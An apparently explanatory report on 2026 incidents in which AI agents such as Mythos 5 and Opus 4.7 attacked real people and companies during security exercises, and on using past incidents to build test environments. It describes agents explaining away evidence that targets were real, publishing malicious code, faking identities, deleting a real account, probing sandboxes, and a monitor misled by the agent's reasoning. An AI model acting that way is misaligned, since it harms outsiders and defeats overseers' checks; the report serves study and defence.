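A sign is evidence of a simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in production, and most of these signs are common in production. Many companies issue their own certificates for internal systems, which an outsider would not recognise. Machines start together after a power cut. An agent called in to restore a real data centre after an outage could easily see unfamiliar certificates, a date later than its training data and a hundred servers that all started at 03:12.

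The prompt's statement that this was a simulation did give the models one good reason to believe it. Suppose that statement makes an agent 95% sure, or odds of 19 to 1. If the agent then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds should fall to 1.9 to 1, or about 66%. A second, independent sign of the same strength should lower the probability to 16%. An agent that explains away each sign will still be 95% sure after both.

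In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) catalogued such explanations for the UK institute. They asked models whether the software maintainer was a real person and checked the answers for 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project with instructions for AI coding assistants in 90% of its answers, and to the mention of AI tools in the maintainer's public profile in 83%, though many human programmers have both. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a legitimate exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

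In about 1% of answers, Mythos 5 treated the fact that independent sources all agreed on the date as a sign of a very good simulation, although such agreement is normally evidence that a setting is real. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An agent that was simply bad at weighing evidence would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction too.

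### Editing the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the PyPI run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't say whether the output was real or simulated.

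This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question and had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. The original model did not always take a position, but that explains only part of the gap. When it did take one, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself judged 31% to be real when it was actively investigating the question in the original run.

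A difference in what a model says about evidence doesn't show that the evidence affects what it does. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which works as follows:

1. Cut the transcript shortly before an action of interest.
2. Edit what the model has just read, for example by adding details of a genuine certificate (or of an obviously fake one).
3. Let the model continue from there many times, while another model writes the replies to its commands.
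4. Compare how often it takes the action with and without the edit.

The researchers made these edits at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. With the original evidence, it said in about 11% of continuations that its target might be real. With stronger evidence that the target was real, this rose to 88%. Yet it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of continuations in both cases, so in at least roughly a third of the continuations with stronger evidence, it must have said that the target might be real and gone ahead anyway. The edits also made no significant difference to its actions when the researchers made them earlier, while it was only exploring.

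Only an unambiguous statement changed the model's behaviour. When the tool's output began with a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A cautious agent would have stopped much sooner, because the flag was worth nothing outside the exercise and a malicious package could harm anyone who installed it. Even a 10% chance that the registry was real should have been enough reason to stop.

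Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, although the evidence for this had not weakened. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked about it, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after it chose the plan, in about 15% some 200 actions later, and in almost none when it published the package.

### Realism cues and authority cues

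A tester should vary realism cues, which indicate that a system is real, separately from authority cues, which indicate what the agent is permitted to do to it. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the target was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89% of the time, yet 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission to be there.

The researchers edited its transcript in three ways and counted how often it took any action against the company's system.

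| What Opus 4.7 had read | Only read public pages or user data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Any action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original transcript | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old (realism cue) | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access (authority cue) | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
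| An instruction from the operator forbidding access (authority cue) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edit about the company's age had no clear effect, which is unsurprising because it contained nothing the model didn't already believe. The notice, which included a prohibition and identified the system as production, almost eliminated the more intrusive actions. The prohibition was probably responsible, since the realism cue had no clear effect by itself.

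Opus 4.7 seems to have inferred that it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. It could have worked this out during the attack, but nothing in the exercise prompted it to.

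Authority cues also worked on Mythos 5, though less reliably. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The figure was 55% when the model had worked for one more turn after the message, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. An instruction at the start of a run of several thousand commands could lose its force in the same way, though the researchers didn't test this. An agent may also follow the limit better if it reads it before starting any out-of-scope work.

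The UK institute's experiment was harsher. Models on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary of their work, a step called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise and, explicitly, that the maintainers were not among the authorised targets. A simulator without internet access then responded to the model's next actions.

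With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would, if asked, say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in 3 of 25.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's result, in which a single clear line prevented publication. Timing and placement may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its line in the newest output, before the model had committed to the plan. The institute resumed the run when the attack was already under way, and its clarifications were spread through a long summary that still listed the attack's next steps. The same factors weakened the scope reminder in Anthropic's experiment. Mythos 5 was the most persistent model, but five others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently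 continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people.

### Operational failure or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. There were good reasons for this view. The prompt contained a false statement about internet access, and the task was to attack something. Such exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that something has gone wrong. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real.

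By September, Anthropic attributed the models' conduct to two forms of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. The edited transcripts were the main new evidence. A model that had honestly mistaken production for a simulation should have changed course as the signs that it was real became stronger, but Mythos 5 did not.

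The encouraging case also looked weaker on closer examination. Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the moment it recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop.

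The September experiments have limits. The edited transcripts already contained a long history of misconduct, which may encourage more of it. Language models wrote the simulated replies and did the grading. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, and a difference as large as 67% versus 23% would remain even with considerable grading error. The company also had no obvious reason to revise its interpretation in a way that made its own models look worse.

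The British incident also tests the operational explanation. Nobody there had misconfigured the internet access, yet Mythos 5 again attacked outsiders and described them as simulated. AISI did make a different mistake, a faulty prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits. But AISI found that agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

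The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This correctly explains how the models reached the internet, since proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It doesn't explain why the models carried on once they were there. It would also give little reassurance to an operator whose agents work on live systems, because those agents have access to production by design.

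The fullest outside account may come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published findings on these incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. For now, the closest to independent evidence is the UK institute's investigation, which also found motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. It used different transcripts and experiments, although the two teams discussed their results as they went.

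### Realism against containment

The UK institute gave its agents open internet access to make the test more realistic, which exposed real people to them. A sealed range would have protected those people, but the agents would have lacked tools that a real attacker has, and the results might have understated what the models can do. AISI had accepted this trade-off with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It no longer provides open access as standard. It is building finer controls over what an agent can reach, adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. In October, AISI (2026) set out the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

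The conflict is smaller for infrastructure agents in one respect, because many production networks restrict outgoing connections. An agent that finds most of the internet blocked therefore has little reason to suspect a test. A provider could test the R1 drain with no outside connection and lose little realism.

Copying production configuration into an emulator creates a different danger. The emulated R1 has the same name, addresses and perhaps passwords as the real router. If somebody forgets to remove a management link between the copy and the live network, a shutdown command intended for the copy could reach the real router. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because its name nearly matched the target's. Here the match would be exact, and the agent would have no way to notice the mistake. The protection has to come from outside the agent, for example by changing every password in the copy and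 confirming before each run that no path to production exists.

Monitoring can miss harm caused by this mistake. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the PyPI incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. With the agent's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's case, the same monitor would have caught the model only because it had written about the harm it was causing. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act if either run flags something.

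More convincing simulations may also make the mistake more likely. As copies improve, agents find them harder to tell from production. Testers want this, but an agent trained in such copies may learn that realistic surroundings are usually fake. Anthropic suspects something like this, since many of its training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive acts acceptable because the website or application was simulated. Unlike in the PyPI case, it was right about the simulation.

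A tester therefore has to decide how to count a run in which the agent correctly says that it is in a simulation and then does something harmful. Excluding such runs would be reasonable if agents could reliably tell simulations from production, but the incidents show that they can't. There is also some evidence from ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence whatever the agent says about its surroundings. The harm rate remains uncertain, because an agent that is sure nobody can be hurt may well act worse than it would in production.

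### Environments that leave permissions unstated

Anthropic did not specify what was off limits in any of its four prompts. The UK institute's prompt listed the targets and a few exclusions, but did not prohibit the agent from acting against people elsewhere on the internet. The institute had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. The later experiments support this for Opus 4.7, but less so for Mythos 5, which sometimes disregarded an explicit prohibition.

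A test result is also harder to interpret when the ticket doesn't say what the agent is allowed to change. An agent that does harm may have misunderstood its limits, which a clearer ticket might fix, or it may have ignored them. Suppose the R1 drain stalls because R2 is rejecting some of the traffic. The agent could finish the drain by changing R2's configuration, but the ticket doesn't mention R2's configuration. The tester can run four versions of this ticket, with and without signs that the network serves real customers, and with and without a line restricting the work to R1. If the signs of real customers make the agent more careful, its caution depends on what it believes about the network, and a good result won't transfer to cases where it mistakes production for a test. If only the restriction makes a difference, the result should transfer to tickets that are equally explicit.

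Many production tickets won't state what the agent is permitted to access. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 23% of replays with a notice forbidding access and 69% without one. If a benchmark put such a notice on every system, but only 30% of production systems had one, the same agent would act against the company in 23% of benchmark runs and about 55% of production runs. To estimate a harm rate, a tester has to leave permissions unstated about as often as real tickets do. Testing whether the agent obeys limits requires stating them, and the tester should repeat that test with the limit many turns back in the transcript.

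Whether the agent is allowed to give up also matters. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times in all and could not. When Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An engineer with a stalled drain can hand the ticket back. If the production agent can do the same but the tested agent can't, the test can exaggerate harm, as impossible tickets do.

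## Checking a test environment against real incidents

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the conduct behind the 2026 incidents. As Anthropic admits, it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and also had no permitted solution. An operator can look for gaps of this kind by comparing its test environment with incidents that have already happened:

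1. Collect every postmortem from a fixed period, including those for near misses, and set some of them aside.
2. For each of the others, list the conditions that the incident needed.
3. Count how many incidents the environment can express, meaning that it can produce all of an incident's conditions together. This share is the environment's coverage.
4. Reproduce each of these failures with a script, without an agent. Then script the correct procedure and check that nothing fails.
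5. Give the agent the task that someone was doing when the incident began, and compare the result with the postmortem.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the incidents set aside, without altering the environment first.

The test environment has to reproduce these conditions together because many outages need several at once. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft's AI services in Sweden failed intermittently for about six hours. According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), a planned deployment cleared a service's caches at the busiest time of day, and two defects sent most lookups past the cache to a backend service. That service's health checks then kept restarting its machines because they could not connect to a database. A copy with the same software but little traffic would probably have handled the deployment without failing.

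Step 4 is easy to skip, but the agent's result can't be interpreted without it. If the commands that caused an outage in production do no damage in the copy, a clean run by the agent is no evidence of safety. Running the scripted correct procedure reveals the opposite fault, a copy that breaks whichever commands are run.

ByteDance already reproduces past incidents in Crescent, though to train new staff. Gao and colleagues also describe an emulated device that sent its log messages to the production collector, which had no way to distinguish it from the real device and reported many links as down. A replica of an outage is meant to produce alarming messages, so an operator has to isolate it before running it.

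Holding back some incidents guards against overfitting. If engineers repair the environment after each mismatch, it will eventually match every incident they have studied. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* recommends a similar precaution for models. The tester divides possible scenarios into a finite list of kinds, finds the kinds the model handles badly, trains it on those, and then tests it on random scenarios of the same kinds that were not used in training. For an emulated network, the best incidents to hold back are those that happened after the engineers finished the environment. Two incidents with the same underlying bug should either both be studied or both be held back. Otherwise, the final check will partly repeat the earlier one.

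### Counting coverage

Microsoft's CrystalNet paper sorts serious incidents in the company's network by root cause. We can use these categories to estimate roughly how many of the incidents could be reproduced in an emulator that runs real firmware but has no forwarding hardware.

| Root cause | Share of incidents | Can the emulator express it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software bugs | 36% | Yes, if the copy runs the faulty software |
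| Configuration errors | 27% | Yes |
| Human error | 6% | Yes, if the mistake is a command |
| Hardware failures | 29% | Mostly not |
| Unidentified | 2% | Unknown |

The first three rows add up to 69%, which is an upper limit on coverage because a bug in a controller or management tool counts only if the copy also includes that program. If half of the software bugs were excluded for this reason, coverage would fall to 51%.

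The figure is much lower for ByteDance, where Gao and colleagues estimate that emulation could catch the third of incidents that network changes caused. The rest came from causes such as traffic bursts, lost capacity and failed devices. The two companies' figures don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft classified incidents by underlying fault and ByteDance by trigger. A firmware bug that appears during a traffic burst would count towards Microsoft's 69% but not towards ByteDance's third.

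The relevant incidents depend on the agent's job. If an agent only carries out planned changes, its test environment should be checked against incidents caused by changes. An agent that repairs outages will also get tickets about traffic bursts and failed devices, so its test environment has to be checked against the whole incident record. An emulator could cover nearly all the incidents relevant to the first agent but only a third of those relevant to the second.

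A plain count also gives a brief slowdown the same weight as a regional outage, so an environment that reproduces only the mild incidents would still get a respectable total. ByteDance grades incidents from 1, the most severe, to 5, and about 80% of those caused by changes were at level 3 or above. An operator could report coverage separately for each level.

The incidents an environment cannot reproduce show what to add to it. Those that Crescent missed include cases where routers repeatedly split traffic by the same rule and overloaded some links. Others came from links that kept failing and recovering, and from faulty management software that interacted with the network. Generated traffic would help reproduce the overloaded links, and running the management software inside the environment would help reproduce the incidents it caused.

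### A command that behaved differently on one maker's routers

On 25 January 2023, customers around the world had trouble reaching Microsoft's cloud after an engineer made a change to a router in Madrid. The software company LeanIX, a customer, reposted Microsoft's final review in *Service Disruption in all regions* (2023). According to the review, the cause was a command that clears a router's database of the internal network's layout. On routers from two makers, the command affects only the router that receives it, but on routers from a third maker, it makes every router in the internal network recompute its database. The network took about an hour and 40 minutes to restore all its routes.

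Microsoft's procedure required engineers to test such a change in an emulator and then in a laboratory. They had recently revised the steps to fix earlier problems, but nobody tested the new version. The emulator therefore had no chance to catch the error. To expose it, a copy would have needed the following features:

| Condition in the outage | What the copy needs | What the tester sees without it |
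| --- | --- | --- |
| One maker's unusual default | That maker's firmware on the router being changed | The command stays local |
| Spread to other routers | Several more routers in the same internal network | One router clears its database and recovers |
| Damage that ends by itself | Checks on packet delivery during the change | The same routes before and after |
| A block list with a gap | The list of forbidden commands as it stood that day | A corrected list stops the command |
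| Alerts that went to other people | The same alert recipients as in production | The agent sees the alarm and stops |

Because the routers eventually recovered their routes, a before-and-after comparison of forwarding tables could have passed the command as safe.

The last row concerns a second mistake. Monitoring alerted the engineers on call within five minutes, but not the engineer making the change, who ran the same operation on another Madrid router 33 minutes after the first. An agent with the same limited view might do the same. A replica that sent every alarm to the agent would make it look more careful than it would be in production.

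This replica can be small. A dozen routers would be enough to show that the command's effects spread, though not how bad the outage would be, because they would recover in seconds instead of 100 minutes. A tester could find the difference between makers without an agent by running the command on each maker's firmware and watching the neighbouring routers. After the outage, Microsoft planned a similar audit of comparable commands across all three makers.

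### A deleted user account

Accounts of damage by AI agents often lack the detail needed to replicate the incidents. Digitalis mentions a widely cited case involving the company Replit, in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. To replicate it, a tester would also need to know which commands the agent ran, what it had read beforehand and what permissions it had.

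Anthropic has given that kind of detail for one of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model spent about its first 1,800 actions on the assigned target and found the real company's application at about action 1,816. By action 1,861 it had downloaded all the users' email addresses, and at about action 1,911 it deleted a user's account. When Anthropic later asked the model about its authority, the model conceded that it had probably deleted a real production record.

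A replica would need a second reachable system with a similar name, user accounts on that system, and a working deletion function. It would also need long runs, because the harmful part began after almost 90% of the original run's 2,074 actions. A benchmark that stops after 20 turns would never reach that part unless the tester started from a recorded transcript. The checker would also have to monitor the second system. If it checked only for the hidden flag, it would record an unsuccessful attempt and miss the deleted account.

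The account also mentions that the model found users such as "ctf@example.com" in the company's database, which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. These users may have strengthened the model's impression that the company was part of the exercise. A tester might not think to include such traces, and a replica that starts clean each time would lack them.

An operator could build an infrastructure version fairly easily. It would give the agent access to two databases with similar names, ask it to clean up one of them, and make that cleanup impossible. Before the agent runs, a script would delete a record from the other database to confirm that the checker detects the deletion.

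### Anthropic's replicas

Anthropic built three kinds of replica with an internal version of Petri, in which an auditor model simulates the environment. The first is an exercise that the agent can solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and it combines elements of Anthropic's incidents and the one at the UK AI Security Institute. The second gives the agent ordinary software, data or operations work that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

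| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The first column comes from 150 runs. Severe harm means the model did at least one of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 had done all of these in reality and caused severe harm again in most runs, so the replica can reproduce the original failure.

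The 82% rate does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do such things in production. In the British institute's original tests, which had real internet access, the model overstepped in 21% of runs by Anthropic's count. Part of the gap between the two rates is intentional, because the auditor actively tries to provoke misconduct and the task is always impossible. Anthropic does not know how often those conditions arise in real use.

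The comparison between models is more informative, but it depends on the replica. Mythos 5 stands out in the exercise, and Anthropic describes it as the worst of its production models in all the replicas, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often in the sandbox scenario. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the exercises and never tried to leave the sandbox. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet its rate in the exercise, 22%, is lower than those of the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An operator might therefore choose a different model depending on which column they used.

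Replaying the original transcripts gives an even less stable ranking of models. Anthropic resumed the transcripts just before the harmful actions and let other models take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay of Mythos 5's run, but in almost no replays of the internal research model's run. Replays take little compute, but the tested model starts from another model's decisions and takes only one turn, so Anthropic has more trust in runs that start from the beginning.

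#### When the model is right about the simulation

In every run with severe harm, the model had described the situation as at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they described the environment as simulated.

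The model's claims that the replica was simulated were correct. Language models had written the messages that appeared to come from people, and Anthropic accepts that this could have revealed the simulation. A harmful run might therefore come from a justified inference or from the same biased reasoning as in the real incidents, and Anthropic did not run the follow-up experiments that could distinguish the two. Järviniemi and colleagues built their own replicas and again found Mythos 5 giving invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated, so at least some of the bias recurs in replicas.

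The same uncertainty applies to the improvement in newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training. It continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward stopping at legitimate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they caused harm less often. This evidence is inconclusive because all the scores come from simulations, which the models may have recognised.

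### Positive controls

The last column of the table could mean that the models would not attack Hugging Face, or that the replica could not have revealed an attack even if they would. A positive control, which is a subject the tester already expects to show the behaviour, distinguishes these explanations. If the test misses the behaviour in that subject, a zero for other subjects is little evidence that they would not show it.

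Anthropic's positive control was a variant of Opus 4.8 that had learned to earn high scores by cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes training an Opus model to do this on 80 environments with flawed scoring. This kind of model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The same model before that training never carried out an unauthorised attack, so it serves as a negative control. The replica can therefore reveal the behaviour, and it doesn't provoke it in every model.

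Qi and colleagues also found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that the control model was misaligned, because it behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy. But in a replica of the British incident, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. A simulation can therefore elicit harmful behaviour from a model that says its targets are real, although none of the production models did this in Anthropic's exercise.

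If the control carries out the attack and a production model never does, the production model might still be prone to it. Its rate might be too low to show up in the runs. The uncertainty range around the control's 38% is roughly 26% to 52%, about what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate in this replica could still be as high as 6%. A production model might also carry out the attack for a reason that doesn't apply to the control, such as mistakenly treating the attack as permitted. The control strongly pursues a high score, and a replica that provokes that kind of model may not provoke others.

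The replica also used deliberately simple exploits, to test the models' willingness rather than their skill. It tested only Anthropic's models, although the agents in the real attack were OpenAI's. The most direct control would be to run the model that caused the incident, as the first replica did with Mythos 5. Without that control, nobody knows whether the simplified version kept the conditions that mattered.

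For the R1 ticket, a control can be a short script that closes the session without waiting, but a tester learns more from several scripts with different waits. One might close the session immediately, another after half the time the routes need, and the last just one second too early. If the checker catches the first two and misses the last, the tester knows that the smallest error it can detect is between one second and half the required wait.

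### Objections to learning from incidents

Few incidents are available, especially for agents. Anthropic has disclosed only four of its own. An environment that can reproduce all four could still, at 95% confidence, cover as few as 47% of all incidents. Reproducing thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90%. These figures assume that the known incidents are a random sample of all incidents, which they rarely are. Near misses and changes that engineers had to undo can enlarge the sample, since they often require the same conditions as an outage.

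Selective reporting is harder to correct. Companies tend to publish large or visible failures, and even an honest search can miss some. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other incidents of similar severity. An operator with access to its own logs could do the same. An outside tester who relies on published postmortems should report coverage of published incidents, not of all incidents in production.

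Postmortems are written with hindsight, so they list the conditions their writers think mattered, and a replica built around a known cause will show that cause. The accounts also change. In its preliminary account of the 2023 outage, reproduced in QContact's *Azure Issue in South Africa*, Microsoft wrote that the command "has different behaviors on different network devices". Microsoft's final review specified that the command was local on two makers' routers and network-wide on a third's. Someone working from the earlier wording could have built a replica with the right command and the wrong mix of routers. Anthropic also corrected its September report to state that the internal research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several.

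Testers can reduce the effect of hindsight by writing down the conditions and the script's expected result before building anything. They can also remove one condition at a time from the finished replica. If the failure still occurs without a condition described as essential in the postmortem, either the postmortem or the replica is wrong.

An agent may also have seen the postmortem in training. The 2023 outage has been public for years, and Anthropic has released the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack for others to study. A model trained on these documents might avoid the famous mistake and still make a similar one. To test for this, a tester can keep the mechanism and change everything recognisable. The replica could replace Madrid with another city, and the database command with a different command that is local on one maker's devices and network-wide on another's. Running the same agent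 on both versions shows how much recognition helps. If the agent avoids the outage in 95% of runs of the original but only 60% of runs of the disguised version, the lower figure is the better guide to how it would handle new incidents. Unpublished incidents reduce the risk of recognition further, as long as nobody uses them for training.

### Shadow runs and limited release

No replica covers a kind of incident that has never occurred, so some evidence has to come from production. In a shadow run, the agent receives a live ticket and the current state of the network and proposes commands that never reach a router, while an engineer does the actual work.

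Shadow runs are a good way to find conditions that the test environment lacks. A provider with 10,000 drains a year would collect about 830 tickets in a month. If its emulator could express all of them, the share of tasks it can't express would be below about 0.4% at 95% confidence, assuming the month was typical. Tickets that the emulator can't express go on the list of repairs. Shadow runs reveal much less about long jobs, because once the agent proposes something that the engineer doesn't do, the live network no longer shows the results of the agent's choices.

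A limited release lets the agent act on a small part of production under close supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses Anthropic's experience with an earlier model to argue for this approach. Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored use. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

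Staged deployment works only if each stage limits the damage. In 2023, Microsoft gave its engineer access to one router at a time, but that router could still send messages to all the others. The company's outage of 30 September 2026 began with updates that were supposed to reach network gateways gradually. A temporary restriction had paused them, and when it expired, many resumed within a short period and overloaded a shared service. Some gateways also passed their health check before they had recovered their routes. The system then updated their backups, and for about 30 minutes neither gateway in a pair had the routes it needed. An agent that updated R1, saw it respond and moved straight on to R2 could cut off customers in the same way. The check between stages should confirm that R1 is carrying traffic, and the pause should be long enough for alarms to reach whoever can stop the agent.

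A filter that reviews each command before it runs can add protection during a limited release, and it can be tested on past incidents. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through the filter in Claude Code's automatic mode. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. In a few runs that were continued after a denial, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the filter also denied. Microsoft's block list in 2023, a simpler filter of this kind, let the damaging command through because nobody had discovered what the command did on that router model.

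The operator must also choose where the agent starts. Quiet routers with few customers are safest, but they may rarely have the conditions that cause harm. After 300 supervised drains without an outage, the harm rate on similar routers could still be about 1%. The result would also be weak evidence about a busy router whose backup is already having problems.
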